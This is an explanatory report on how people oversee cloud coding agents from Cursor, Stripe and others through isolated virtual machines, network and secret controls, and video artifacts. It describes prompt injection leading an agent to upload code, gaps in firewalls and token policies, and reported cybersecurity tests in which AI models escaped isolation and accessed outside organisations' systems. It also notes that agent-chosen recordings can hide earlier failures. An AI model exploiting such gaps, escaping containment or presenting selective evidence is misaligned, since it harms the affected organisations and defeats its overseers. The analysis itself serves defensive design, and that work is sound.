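# Oversight of autonomous coding agents in isolated virtual machines

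## Cloud coding agents and the path from a request to merged code

A cloud coding agent is an AI system that writes and tests code on a remote machine and submits the result without step-by-step human direction. A developer sends it a request, often as a chat message, does other work, and later receives a proposed change to review. Oversight is what people do to limit, watch, interrupt and check the agent's work.

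Two companies have described their agents in some detail. Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI and sells cloud agents to other firms. It began offering them around the middle of 2025. Ma writes in *What we've learned building cloud agents* that they looked at the time like a simple extension of agents that run on laptops. On 24 February 2026 Cursor released a version that gives every agent an isolated virtual machine, which is a software-defined computer with its own operating system, separated from other machines and assigned to one agent run. Nelle and Robbins announced in *Cursor agents can now control their own computers* that agents could now start the software they had changed, click through it and attach a recording to their proposal. They credited cloud agents with more than 30% of the changes Cursor merged into its own code.

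The payments company Stripe built coding agents called Minions for its own engineers. Stripe's *Minions*, an engineering post by Alistair Gray, introduced them in February 2026. By Stripe's count, Minions produce more than a thousand merged changes a week, in code that handles over $1 trillion of payments a year.

### One small change, made by hand

Cursor's editor used to show the same label, "Read lints", after every check by a linter, a program that scans code for likely mistakes. Someone wanted the label to show the result instead, such as "No linter errors" or "Found 3 errors".

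Suppose a developer makes this change herself. The code is stored in a repository. In its glossary, GitHub, a code-hosting service, compares a repository to a project's folder that also keeps every file's history. The developer creates a branch, a parallel version of the repository, so that her work doesn't change the main version. She edits a few lines and saves them as a commit, a recorded change with a unique identifier, an author and a time. A diff shows the lines she added and removed between two commits.

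She then pushes the branch, which sends her commits to the shared copy, and opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes submitted for checks and review before it joins the shared code. Continuous integration (CI) builds the software with her changes and runs automated tests. A colleague reads the diff and asks for a clearer variable name, so she pushes another commit, which automatically updates the pull request. After her colleague approves it, she merges the pull request, which adds the changes to the main branch.

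A repository's settings determine how much of this it enforces. An administrator has to turn on branch protection, a set of platform rules that block a merge until specified approvals and checks are in place. GitHub notes that only some repositories require an approving review.

Users see the new label only after deployment, which puts the merged code into production, the version they use. In some setups, merging triggers deployment. Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup* describes one in which a team links a repository to the hosting service Vercel, and Vercel automatically deploys later commits to the default branch. The merge is then the last decision anyone makes before the change goes live. If the label is wrong, the developer can revert the pull request, and GitHub opens a new pull request that undoes the merge.

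### The same change, made by a cloud agent

Nelle and Robbins describe how a cloud agent handled the label task at Cursor. The run began with a written request. A person can send one from the web, a phone, the desktop editor or Slack, by tagging Cursor in a GitHub comment or an issue in the task tracker Linear, or through an API. Stripe's engineers mostly tag the Minions app in the Slack thread where they are already discussing the problem, and the agent receives the whole thread as context.

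Next, a machine starts. Cursor prepares a disk in advance: it takes a base image, clones the repositories onto it, runs an install script that fetches the software the project depends on, and saves the result. Each new agent's machine boots from that disk, then startup commands launch anything that must keep running, such as a database. The agent receives passwords and keys as environment variables, which are named values that programs on the machine can read. Stripe keeps a pool of warmed-up cloud servers, called devboxes, and aims to have one ready within ten seconds.

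The agent then edits files on a separate branch. In Cursor's product, the model largely chooses its own sequence of steps. Stripe fixes part of the sequence in code. The second part of Stripe's *Minions* describes a "blueprint" that alternates between steps that give the model wide latitude, such as "Implement task", and steps that run ordinary code without a model, such as running the linters or pushing the branch. A Minion cannot skip the linters because the model does not control whether they run.

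To test the label, the agent tried a file with several type errors and a file with none in Cursor's desktop app on its own machine. It recorded a video of the clean file showing "No linter errors". This video is an artifact, which is a video, screenshot or log that the agent produces to show what it did. Cursor's agents attach artifacts to the pull request so a reviewer can see the result without downloading the branch.

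The two companies differ on who opens the pull request. Cursor's agents can open it themselves. At Stripe, a Minion pushes its branch and prepares the text of the pull request. The engineer who started the run then looks at the code, opens the pull request if the code seems good, and asks another engineer for a review, so two people look at the code before it merges. Cameron Bernhardt, an engineering manager at Stripe quoted by InfoQ (2026), also said that people review all Minion code.

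Stripe and Cursor also set different limits on retries when CI fails. A Stripe Minion gets one more chance to fix failing tests. After the second CI run, the branch goes back to its human operator, because further rounds take time and money and Stripe sees diminishing returns from them. According to Cursor's *Capabilities*, Cursor's agents follow up on up to ten CI failures per pull request. They stop earlier if a person pushes a commit to the branch or sends the agent a message, and they ignore checks that were already failing before the agent's change.

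A Cursor agent may also keep working after it opens a pull request. It can subscribe to events, end its turn, and resume when a reviewer comments or a test run finishes, for up to 180 days. The branch can therefore change after a reviewer has read it, even if no one has made a new request.

Both companies still describe merging as ordinarily following a human decision. Nelle and Robbins write that a developer's role is now more about setting direction and "deciding what ships". They also state a goal of codebases in which agents merge pull requests, manage releases and monitor production. Cursor has already moved some way from line-by-line checking. In *How we set up our cloud agent environment*, Hogan and Saripalli report that for many tasks engineers merge and deploy an agent's code without running the branch on their own computers.

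### Why each agent got its own machine

Autocomplete, the earliest widespread form of AI coding help, proposes the next piece of code while a developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores each proposal. An agent on a laptop takes an instruction, edits several files and runs commands while the developer watches and replies. *The third era of AI software development* (Truell, 2026) treats these as the first two eras and cloud agents as the third. Truell is Cursor's chief executive, so he has a commercial interest in his forecast that cloud agents will do the vast majority of development work within a year. He reports that among Cursor's customers, autocomplete had about 2.5 times as many users as agents in March 2025, but by February 2026 agents had twice as many users as autocomplete.

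Agents running on one laptop compete for its processor and memory and can overwrite each other's work, which limits how many a developer can practically use at once. Anthropic (2026), introducing a talk by Robbins, puts the limit at one or two tasks at a time. Running agents on separate machines removes the competition for resources. Stripe's engineers commonly use one devbox per task and may have half a dozen running.

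Stripe considered two lighter options: git worktrees, which keep edits apart by giving one repository several working folders on the same computer, and containers, which isolate programs from one another. Gray objects that the two are hard to combine, and that an agent with the full power of a developer's command line is hard to constrain on the developer's laptop, where it could use that person's credentials to do damage. Stripe's agreement with Cursor on this point is stronger evidence than another vendor's would be, because Stripe does not sell Minions and built devboxes for human engineers before coding agents existed.

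The remaining reason is testing. An agent with a whole computer can start the program, open it in a browser and check whether the change works. Hogan and Saripalli recount that when Cursor first moved its own code to Linux virtual machines, agents were still bad at running it, because starting the software took a complicated set of commands that developers had memorised. Written instructions helped only a little. The agents became reliable after the team built a single command-line tool, anydev, that starts every service and restarts the ones that fail.

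Moving the agent off the laptop also removed a safeguard. AI Central's *Building Around the Builders* points out that during an interactive session, the developer's judgment continuously checks what the agent touches and produces. Stripe's agents run with full permissions and no confirmation prompts, on the argument that a mistake can damage only one devbox. Oversight now has to come from confining the agent to its machine and reviewing the result, rather than from checking each action.

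### Runs that start with no person present

In the label example a person asked for the change, but a cloud agent can also start on a schedule or in response to an event, using the automations Cursor launched on 5 March 2026. *Build agents that run automatically* (Pertschuk, Kaplan and Ma, 2026) describes several automations that Cursor runs on its own code. In one, an agent reviews recently merged code every morning, writes missing tests and opens a pull request. In another, an agent responds to an alert from the incident service PagerDuty by reading logs and recent changes, then sends the on-call engineers a message with a proposed fix attached.

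The list of possible triggers in Cursor's *Automations* is long:

- a clock, at preset intervals or by a custom schedule;
- repository events, including a new pull request, a push, a comment, a label, a finished CI check and a merge;
- messages, emoji reactions and new channels in Slack;
- new or changed issues in Linear, and errors that the monitoring service Sentry detects;
- PagerDuty incidents;
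- a webhook, which is a private web address that any other program can call to start a run.

A merge can trigger an agent's run, so one agent's merged work can start another agent. Cursor does not let pull requests from forks (copies of a repository that outsiders control) start an automation before they merge, because running external code with the repository's permissions is unsafe.

Anthropic offers a comparable product, Routines for Claude Code, whose runs start on a schedule, through an API or on a GitHub event. AI Central reports daily limits of five runs on the Pro plan and twenty-five on Team and Enterprise accounts. Stripe documents a partly automated process. When its CI system detects a flaky test, one that passes and fails unpredictably, software writes a ticket with a button that an engineer must press to start a Minion.

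When the trigger is fully automatic, the human request is a standing instruction. The person who wrote it may have done so months earlier and may never learn of the event that started the run.

### Where oversight can act

Some controls take effect before the agent does anything. An administrator decides which repositories the agent can reach, which secrets it receives and which tools it may call. An egress policy sets which outside addresses its machine may contact. Stripe has built nearly 500 internal tools for its agents and gives a Minion only a small subset by default. Cursor asks users to set a spend limit when they first start cloud agents, which caps the cost of a run that goes wrong.

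Cursor and Stripe both let engineers watch an agent's actions live or review them later. According to Cursor's *Cloud Agents*, a teammate with access to the repository can open a run and read the conversation, but can send the agent instructions only if an administrator has allowed it. The person who started a Cursor agent can message it or take over its desktop. Teams using Cursor can also keep audit and policy checks active by installing hooks, small scripts that run at fixed moments, such as before the agent executes a command. Hooks start only once the agent has a machine it can write to, so they miss any earlier read-only exploration. Stripe's software for running Minions omits the interruption and steering features that supervised agents have, and an engineer who dislikes the direction of a run mostly responds when it ends.

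CI, artifacts, a reviewer and branch protection all help check a change before it is merged. The reviewer can reject an entire run at this point, which wastes some computing. How well the review works depends on how closely the reviewer looks, and parallel agents produce pull requests faster than one person ever did.

After the merge, companies can test the code again, monitor it in production and revert it. Cursor runs a security-review agent on every push to its main branch. Pertschuk, Kaplan and Ma explain that an agent run at this stage does not hold up a pull request, so it can take longer and look for subtler flaws. But any flaw it finds is already in the shared code, and may already have reached users if merging triggers deployment.

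### Who asked, wrote, edited, approved and merged

The developer who changed the label by hand chose the task, wrote the code, revised it after comments and merged it. Someone else approved the change, but she could have merged it without approval in a repository that didn't require reviews. With a cloud agent, this work splits into five roles, which different people or programs may fill.

- Who asked: the person whose request started the run. For an automation, the nearest equivalent is the author of the standing instruction.
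- Who wrote: the person or system that produced the code in its first version.
- Who edited: anyone who changed that code before the merge. Stripe's engineers sometimes finish an incomplete Minion run themselves, and a Cursor user can make edits through the agent's desktop.
- Who approved: the person or system whose review satisfied the repository's rules. At Cursor this may be another agent, since one of its automations classifies pull requests by risk and approves the low-risk ones.
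- Who merged: the person or system that added the change to the shared branch.

Companies already make some of these distinctions when they count code changes. Stripe's weekly figure for Minions covers only changes with no human-written code. Stripe's *Developer keynote* separates these from the much larger number of pull requests that engineers create with AI assistance, where a person may have written and edited much of the code.

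The names attached to a change on GitHub do not always show who did what. Cursor's help page *Cloud Agents* explains that the agent appears as the author of its commits, and that review rules that check the author will not count the person who started the run as an author. Yet an automation set to run as its creator opens pull requests under that person's GitHub account, while any approvals it gives appear under "cursor". One change can therefore carry an agent's name on the code and a developer's name on the pull request, even if that developer was away when the run began.

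## What an isolated virtual machine confines and what it lets out

A virtual machine separates a cloud agent from other agents, the developer's laptop and the physical computer that hosts it. The agent still has to download packages, sign in to services, look up information and submit its code. Each of these tasks requires a connection outside the machine, and isolation alone doesn't control what passes through that connection.

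### Worktrees, containers and virtual machines

A git worktree separates only the edits, so an agent on a laptop can still read the developer's other files and use her saved credentials.

A container hides other programs' files and processes from the code inside it, but containers on one computer share its kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and handles every request to open a file or use the network. Vercel points out that a vulnerability in the shared kernel can undermine the boundary between containers. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes control of that kernel must still break through the virtualization software to reach the host computer.

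According to Cursor's *Security overview*, each agent runs in its own microVM, a small virtual machine with a reduced set of virtual hardware, and cannot see another agent's code or state. The microVMs run on software called Firecracker. Cursor keeps them in a separate Amazon Web Services (AWS) account from the rest of its production systems, which should limit what an agent could reach if it escaped.

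Docker, which makes widely used container software, also chose microVMs for its agent sandboxes. One reason, according to Docker's *Why MicroVMs*, is that coding agents often have to build and run containers, and a copy of Docker inside the microVM lets them do so without privileges on the host. Docker claims that an agent that tries to escape "hits a wall". Vercel, which also has a commercial interest in the subject, is more cautious and says that the virtualization software and the host's interfaces can have vulnerabilities too, so a separate kernel doesn't make an environment escape-proof.

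Copies of the machine's contents also exist outside it. Cursor deletes an idle machine but keeps an encrypted snapshot of its disk, including the cloned code, until the snapshot has gone unused for 90 days. Customers cannot delete a snapshot sooner. Cursor also keeps the transcript indefinitely by default, though customers can delete it on demand.

### The network

An attacker can plant instructions in the web pages, issues and documentation that an agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Cursor's agents run every terminal command without asking for approval, and Cursor's *Secrets & Network* warns that an attacker could use prompt injection to make an agent upload code to a malicious website. The virtual machine doesn't stop the upload, because it is ordinary network traffic, but an egress policy can if someone has set one.

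By default, Cursor's agents can reach any address on the internet. Customers can restrict agents to a standard list of domains plus any they add, or to only the domains they add. Even in the strictest mode, agents can reach Cursor's own services and the services that host code, because they need both to work.

OpenAI chose the opposite default for Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts run with full internet access, but the agent has none unless the customer turns it on. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent falls in between, with a firewall that is on by default and permits a recommended list of hosts, mostly sources of software packages. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request that shows the reviewer the address and the command that tried to reach it.

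A policy's effect also depends on who can change it. At Cursor, a user's own setting overrides the team administrator's, and a setting on a saved environment (the stored configuration from which agents start) overrides both. Only Enterprise customers can lock the team's policy so that users cannot change it.

An allowlist controls where data can go but doesn't check what the data contains, and it can easily become too broad. For example, Cursor customers who want agents to upload videos and screenshots in a restricted mode have to permit one specific address on Amazon's storage service. Cursor warns them not to use a wildcard to permit all similar addresses, because that would open every storage bucket in the region, including any that an attacker owns.

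Code-hosting services pose a similar problem because they stay reachable in every mode and anyone can open an account on them. Hogan and Saripalli list "scoped and proxied git remote access" among the protections Cursor added, meaning that it limits the agent's access to the code host and routes it through an intermediary. Cursor also offers a proxy that sends all git traffic from a small set of known addresses. A company can then set its code host to refuse connections from any other address, which protects the host from outsiders but doesn't restrict where the agent sends data.

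Most egress policies stay the same throughout a run, so they have to be broad enough for its most demanding step, which is usually installing software. The network and hosting company Cloudflare sells isolated environments called Sandboxes, and its *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes how customers can change the rules while one is running. In Cloudflare's example, the sandbox can contact GitHub and a package registry while it clones the repository and installs dependencies. The customer's program then blocks all web traffic for the rest of the run.

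### Secrets and identities

Cursor's agents reach a company's code through an app that an administrator installs on the company's GitHub or GitLab organization, so they don't use a developer's own credentials. An agent can open only repositories that the person who started it can open. If that person can read every repository the company has authorised, the agent can too, but administrators can put sensitive repositories on a blocklist.

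Agents may also need passwords and keys for other services. Cursor sorts these into types according to what the agent should see:

- Environment variables are visible to the agent and suit harmless settings, such as a public web address.
- Runtime secrets also reach the machine as environment variables, but Cursor replaces their values with a placeholder in tool results, transcripts, commits and commit messages.
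- Build secrets are available only while Cursor builds the machine's disk image, and the running agent never receives them.

Hogan and Saripalli write that redaction keeps an agent from reading secret values "even if it tries", but this claim is about what the model sees. If the secret is a database password, a test program started by the agent has to read it from the environment to connect to the database. A malicious package could read it the same way and send it to any address the egress policy permits, without the password ever appearing in the transcript. Cursor also notes that people who use the machine's terminal can see runtime secrets. Redaction and secret scanning of commits mainly prevent accidental leaks, while the egress policy and the password's permissions limit deliberate theft.

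Short-lived identity tokens avoid storing a lasting key. Cursor's *OIDC tokens* (the name refers to OpenID Connect, a standard for proving identity) describes how an agent uses one to sign in to a service such as AWS:

1. The agent asks a local program on its machine for a token and names the service that will receive it.
2. Cursor signs a token that identifies the run, its owner and the intended service.
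3. The agent sends the token to the service.
4. The service checks the signature and the details, and decides what access to give.

The token expires after five minutes, so an attacker who copies it has little time to use it, but malicious code still running on the machine can request another. Cursor says that the token identifies the run as a whole and that any process that can reach the local program can get one, including code the agent has downloaded. Such a process cannot get a token for a different agent's run.

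Much of the protection depends on how the customer configures the service that receives the token. Cursor's sample policy for AWS accepts any subject that begins with "user:". Since every Cursor user's subject has that form, the sample doesn't limit access to one company, and Cursor tells customers to restrict it to a particular user, service account or team. AWS policies can check only the token's subject and intended recipient, so they cannot limit access by repository, even though the token may list the repositories.

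Cloudflare's design keeps passwords and keys out of the machine. A proxy outside the machine intercepts each web request. If the request is going to the company's code host, for example, the proxy adds the password and forwards it. Cloudflare compares this with three common methods. Ordinary keys are simple, but the customer has to trust that the machine won't leak them. Identity tokens expire quickly, but many services don't accept them. Custom proxies are the most flexible but have been hard to build, a problem Cloudflare's product is meant to solve.

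The proxy has to decrypt an encrypted request before it can add a password. Cloudflare creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox so that the sandbox trusts the proxy. The customer's code in the proxy can then read, log, change or reject the request. Cloudflare's examples include a rule that rejects everything except GET requests, which normally only retrieve data.

An agent that never holds a password can't leak it, but it can still misuse the access that the password provides. If the proxy adds an administrator's key to every request, a misled agent can do whatever the administrator can, so the customer still has to write rules about which requests to allow.

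### Tools that act outside the machine

Coding agents often use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to call other software. A tool might search internal documentation, query a database or update a ticket. Cursor supports two MCP setups, which expose different things to the agent.

When the agent uses an HTTP tool, its request goes to Cursor's backend, which adds the credentials and forwards the request. Cursor recommends this arrangement because the credentials never enter the agent's machine. A stdio tool runs inside the machine, so the agent can read the tool's configuration and any keys in it.

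The recommended arrangement protects the credentials better, but Cursor's backend sends the request to the outside service, not the agent's machine. An allowlist on the machine may therefore have no effect on what the tool does. GitHub likewise says that its own firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, not MCP tools or the steps that prepare the machine. It adds that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall.

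The tool's own permissions are then the main control. Cursor makes each user sign in separately to MCP tools that require OAuth, a standard for granting one program access to another, even if the whole team shares the tool. The agent's access to the outside service then depends on the user's account. Stripe runs a separate security system to prevent Minions from using their tools destructively. Gray doesn't explain which actions count as destructive or how the system detects them.

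### The code that the agent submits

The code an agent writes is meant to leave the virtual machine, and it often runs elsewhere before anyone has read it. At Stripe, CI tests a branch from a Minion, the company's coding agent, before the engineer looks at it. CI systems commonly hold their own credentials, so code that was harmless on the agent's machine may be able to cause harm there.

By default, GitHub doesn't run automated workflows on Copilot's code until someone with write access to the repository approves them, although a customer can turn off this requirement. GitHub also lets Copilot push to only one branch and doesn't let it approve or merge a pull request.

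Cursor lists among its protections that its agents open draft pull requests, and says "Nothing merges until a person reviews the change." Whether that is true depends on how a company sets up its repository. At Cursor itself, an automation approves low-risk pull requests. Cursor also signs every commit an agent makes, which GitHub then marks as "Verified". This confirms that the commit came from Cursor's agent, not that anyone has checked the code.

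An agent's videos and screenshots can leave the virtual machine along with its code. If a customer lets Cursor's agents post them in GitHub pull requests, Cursor gives each file a long, hard-to-guess web address, and anyone who has the address can open the file without signing in. A recording of an unreleased feature could therefore reach people who have no access to the repository.

### Stripe's case against confirmation prompts

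Agents on a laptop typically ask before they run a command. Stripe argues that Minions don't need to ask, because a devbox limits the damage from any mistake. A permission prompt would also stop an unattended run until somebody answered.

Stripe's devboxes support this argument better than most cloud machines would. They are rented AWS servers in Stripe's QA environment, where the company tests software. Stripe says that Minions on them have no access to real user data, production services or "arbitrary network egress". An earlier Stripe post made the stronger claim that devboxes are isolated from the internet. The later wording could allow connections to approved destinations.

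If a Minion deletes files or breaks a test service, an engineer can discard the devbox and take another from the pool. Approving each command would take more effort than replacing the devbox. But a devbox holds copies of Stripe's main repositories, so Stripe still relies on network restrictions to keep its source code private.

The argument doesn't cover actions that take effect outside the devbox. If a tool call changes an internal system, replacing the devbox won't undo the change. Stripe's separate controls on tools suggest that the company recognises this. A mistake in the submitted code can also reach CI, and then software that moves real money.

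Confirmation prompts would do little to prevent faulty code, because a person who permits an agent to edit a file or run the tests learns little about whether the finished change is correct. Reading the whole change at the end is a better check, and Stripe requires it. Stripe's argument therefore holds for commands whose effects stay on the devbox, as long as the company separately controls tools and reviews code.

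The argument is harder to extend to Cursor's default settings. Cursor's agents also run commands without approval, but with these settings they have full internet access, and customers may give them working credentials. Cursor argues that an unattended agent with "egress restrictions and minimal permissions" can be more tightly confined than a developer's laptop. That is plausible, but the customer has to add the egress restrictions.

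Any such argument also assumes that the isolation works. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 its models got past isolation controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. These incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, not in commercial coding products, and OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the company's production safeguards would have detected the activity, and OpenAI plans more monitoring.

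### Machines that the customer runs

Some companies don't want an agent to run commands on a vendor's computers. In *Run cloud agents on machines you manage*, Pertschuk announced on 2 September 2026 that Cursor's agents could work on pools of machines inside a customer's network. Companies may want this because a policy requires it or because the agent needs internal services or special hardware, such as Macs for iPhone apps.

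The customer starts a program called a worker, which opens an outgoing connection to Cursor. Cursor's system runs the model, decides on the next step and sends an instruction through that connection, such as to edit a file or run a command. The worker carries it out and returns the result, which Cursor uses to decide on the next step. Cursor never opens a connection into the customer's network, so the customer doesn't need to allow incoming connections.

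The repository stays on the customer's machine, but Pertschuk acknowledges that the results sent to Cursor may contain code and that Cursor may process and store transcripts. This arrangement can satisfy a rule that the working copy and the commands must stay inside the company's network, but not a rule that no code may leave it.

Cursor's *Choose where Cloud Agents run* distinguishes a "Team Pool", which a company manages centrally, from "My Machines", which connects one user's laptop or server. The table compares control of these machines with control of Cursor's own machines, Stripe's devboxes and Cloudflare's Sandboxes.

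| Design | Who runs the machine | What governs network access | Where the agent's credentials come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor-hosted machine | Cursor | Settings that the customer chooses in Cursor | Cursor's encrypted store, or short-lived tokens |
| Team Pool | The customer's team | The customer's own network | The customer, plus secrets copied from Cursor if the team turns this on |
| My Machines | One user | The machine's existing network | Credentials already on the machine |
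| Stripe devbox | Stripe | Stripe's QA environment | Stripe |
| Cloudflare Sandbox | Cloudflare | Proxy rules that the customer writes | The proxy, which adds them outside the sandbox |

Customers who move the work onto their own machines also take over much of the security. Only the list of repositories carries over from a saved Cursor environment, not the egress policy or any other setting. A team that runs a pool of machines has to update them, rotate credentials, respond to incidents and reset each virtual machine between runs, because leftover files from one run could affect the next.

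The strength of the isolation also depends on which machine the customer chooses. Pertschuk quotes an AWS product manager who recommends microVMs that run in the customer's own AWS account. Cloudflare offers an isolated container for each Cursor session. A user can also connect an ordinary laptop through My Machines. The agent then has that laptop's credentials and network access, a risk Stripe avoided by moving its agents to devboxes.

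## Videos, screenshots and logs as evidence of the agent's work

An isolated machine limits the damage an agent can do, but the reviewer of its pull request also needs to know whether the change works. Cursor's agents and several competing products supply artifacts that help show this, such as a video of the new feature in use. The agent chooses the test, operates the software and makes the recording, so the reviewer's evidence comes from the same system that wrote the code.

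Companies that sell coding agents make strong claims for these recordings. Hogan and Saripalli write that Cursor's agents can "prove the correctness of their work to the user". In a tutorial for Antigravity, its platform for coding agents, Google says that artifacts "solve the trust gap", because developers previously had to read the code to check a claimed fix. A recording can show convincingly that a program did something once, but it is much weaker evidence that the program will behave correctly in cases it doesn't show.

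### How an agent makes a recording

Cursor runs a marketplace for plugins, which are add-ons to its product. It wanted each plugin's page to link to the source code of the plugin's components, and it gave the job to a cloud agent. The request, which Nelle and Robbins reproduce, told the agent to test the links with a plugin from the database company Prisma. An agent makes a recording like this in five steps:

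1. It starts the software on its own machine and opens it, in this case by loading the marketplace page.
2. It operates the software with the machine's mouse and keyboard. Cognition, which makes a cloud coding agent called Devin, explains that Devin works from still images. Devin takes a screenshot, chooses a button or field, clicks or types, and takes another screenshot to see what happened.
3. It calls a tool that records the screen, which Cursor named recordScreen. In the plugin recording, the agent goes to the Prisma plugin and clicks each component to check its link.
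4. It saves the video as a file, and its machine uploads the file to Cursor's storage.
5. It attaches the video to the pull request or posts it in the Slack thread where someone reported the bug.

The upload can fail without any warning. On Cursor's forum, a customer running agents on self-hosted machines reported that finished runs had no artifacts. The reply in *V1 artifacts not listed for finished runs (self-hosted workers)* explains that a background program sends each file to Cursor's storage, and Cursor lists the files that have arrived. If the customer's egress policy blocks the upload, the run still ends with the status "finished" and the list stays empty. A reviewer who sees no video can't tell from the list whether the agent never made one or the network blocked it.

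### Chosen demonstrations and continuous recordings

Cursor's documentation describes artifacts as files the agent creates to demonstrate its work, and the agent may not create any. When a user complained about missing videos (ZoellaB, in *Cursor iOS doesn’t create demo videos*), Cursor replied that cloud agents "don't always record demos" and do so more reliably when the request asks for one. In that case the agent made a video only after the user asked. Cursor suggested putting a standing instruction in AGENTS.md, a file of directions for agents that a team keeps in its repository. Some secondary accounts give the impression that Cursor films everything its agents do. For example, the software company Apidog wrote on its blog that every agent run "produces rich artifacts", including videos.

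Whether an agent records a demonstration of its work can also depend on the model. Two users who replied to Cursor's forum announcement, *Cloud Agents with Computer Use*, said that Cursor's own Composer model failed to record a demonstration of a task, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic succeeded.

In a continuous recording, the agent doesn't choose what to show. Upstash, which rents out machines for agents, offers browser recordings that cover every tab and include everything an AI task does, and recommends them for audit trails. The customer starts and stops the recording, which lasts ten minutes at most and ends early after three minutes without activity on screen, so it would capture only part of an hour-long run. Cloudflare's *Session recording* describes recordings that store page changes, mouse and keyboard events, and page visits as structured data. This data is easier for a program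 to search than video, but a person can't simply watch it.

A demonstration that an agent chooses to record usually leaves out earlier failures. According to Cursor, an agent that finds a problem keeps working on the code and records a walkthrough when it is done, so a reviewer sees the successful attempt. If three attempts at a feature exposed a timing problem before the fourth worked, the video could look the same as if the feature had worked immediately.

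The transcript is a fuller record because Cursor stores the prompts, the model's responses and the tool calls from the whole run. It is also much longer, and few reviewers will read all of it for a small change. Software can search transcripts across many runs, which helps with monitoring but doesn't show a reviewer whether a particular feature works.

### What other products record

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent documents its work mainly in text. Its session logs show what GitHub calls the model's "internal monologue" and the tools it used to read the repository, change files and check its work. In March 2026, GitHub (2026) expanded the logs to include the setup steps that run before the agent starts, such as cloning the repository and starting the firewall. In July 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that Copilot could also operate a web browser and put screenshots in its pull request. That announcement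 doesn't mention video.

After opening a pull request, Devin offers to test its change. It first sends the user a short test plan, meant to cover the one flow that best shows that the feature works. It then returns a video with text labels and a report with screenshots. When Cognition announced Devin 2.2, it said that the recordings let users ["review every detail of its work"](#). Cognition claims less in its documentation, where it describes the videos as "short and focused" and sends customers who need broader coverage to their test suites and CI.

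Google's Antigravity, launched in November 2025 (Google, 2025), runs on the developer's own computer, so it isn't a cloud coding agent in the sense used here. Its agents "might" produce screenshots from before and after a change, a browser recording or a written walkthrough. An unofficial copy of Google's *Browser Subagent View* describes a more systematic record, with a screenshot for each browser action and a red dot where the agent clicked.

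The agent from Warp, which sells a command-line program and cloud agents, produces both screenshots and videos. Warp's *Testing with Computer Use and video recordings* says that a prompt such as "verify the fix works" will lead the agent to make a video without an explicit request to record.

The table shows who can see this material and what each company's documentation says about how long it lasts.

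| Product | Who can see it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | People with access to the run, or anyone with the link if the customer embeds files in GitHub | Indefinitely by default; some Enterprise teams can choose 90 days |
| Devin | People who receive the attachment in Devin's web app or Slack | The file stays on Devin's machine; Cognition gives no period |
| Antigravity | The developer, in the application | Google's tutorial gives no period |
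| Copilot | The person who started or joined the session, in a personal list; each commit also links to the logs | GitHub calls the link permanent but gives no period for the logs |
| Warp | People with access to the run, or anyone with the link in "Embed" mode | Warp's recording guide gives no period |

Cursor's indefinite retention has some practical limits. Deleting a transcript also deletes its videos and screenshots. If a team chooses the 90-day limit, Cursor deletes older conversations, and switching the limit off later doesn't bring them back. Cursor's API can download artifacts only from agents created in the last six months, so a company that wants to collect recordings automatically for a yearly audit would have to copy them within six months of each agent's creation.

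Cursor's embedded files open without a login because GitHub's system for displaying images needs public addresses. Cursor points out that GitHub itself used public addresses for all attachments to issues and pull requests until May 2023. By default, Warp's pull requests instead contain a link that works only for people with access to the run, according to its *Screenshots and videos in pull requests*. The reviewer has to open another site, but this is the better default for software that displays customer data or unreleased features. Warp also labels typing in its videos as "typing…" so that the label doesn't reveal a password, though text that the application itself displays could still appear.

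### What a video can establish

A video is most convincing when one example is enough to settle the question. Cursor sent an agent a description of a suspected vulnerability that would let a web page steal a user's clipboard contents. The agent built a web page that exploited the flaw and opened it in Cursor's built-in browser. Nelle and Robbins say the video shows the whole attack, in which the agent copies a test identifier to the clipboard, loads the page, and clicks a button that takes the identifier and displays it. The agent also added the page to the repository.

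If the recording is genuine, one successful attack is enough to show that the vulnerability exists, at least in the version on the agent's machine. The saved page is better evidence, because an engineer can use it to repeat the attack without relying on the video. However, the page is also working attack code that the agent put in the repository, and a reviewer should notice it before merging the branch.

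Similarly, when someone reports a bug in Warp's open-source program, Warp starts an agent to reproduce the bug on video before anyone reviews a proposed fix. Warp calls such a video unambiguous because it "either shows the bug or it doesn't". This is right when the video shows the bug, but a bug that doesn't appear may still occur on a different computer or after a slightly different series of clicks.

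Showing that a change is correct is harder, because the change also has to work in cases the agent didn't try. For example, Nelle and Robbins say the agent wrote Cursor's linter label as "Found N errors", where N is the number of problems, but they mention tests only with several errors and with none. Taken literally, that label would read "Found 1 errors" when there was one problem. A reviewer could spot this in a few seconds by reading the code, but could watch the video many times without seeing it.

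Longer tests cover more cases, but their recordings are harder to review. Cursor asked an agent to check that everything worked on its documentation site. The agent spent 45 minutes on this and then listed the features it had tested, including search, the table of contents, the feedback form and the switch between light and dark themes. The list doesn't establish that search works for every kind of query or that the menus work on a phone. Few people will watch a 45-minute test in full, so most will rely on the agent's summary, even though they would need the recording to check it.

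Other faults never appear on a screen. A page can display the right information while storing a password unsafely, making a needlessly slow database query, or showing the same information to someone who shouldn't have access. In the plugin example, clicking a link confirms that it opens the correct file, but not what the server does with a plugin whose source address an attacker has altered. Automated tests and a careful reading of the diff are more likely to find such a fault.

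A convincing video may make reviewers less likely to read the code carefully. Cognition says it wants a reviewer to watch the recording, immediately think "yep, it works", and merge the pull request. That is reasonable for a change to a button's color, but not for a change to payments or permissions, where the most serious faults may not show in the recording.

### How the recorded code can differ from the submitted code

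The marketplace page in the plugin example was behind a feature flag, a switch in the code that controls who can see a feature. The agent bypassed the flag to test the page, then restored it before pushing the branch. It also rebased the branch, moving its changes on top of the latest version of the main branch. It resolved conflicts with newer changes and combined its work into a single commit.

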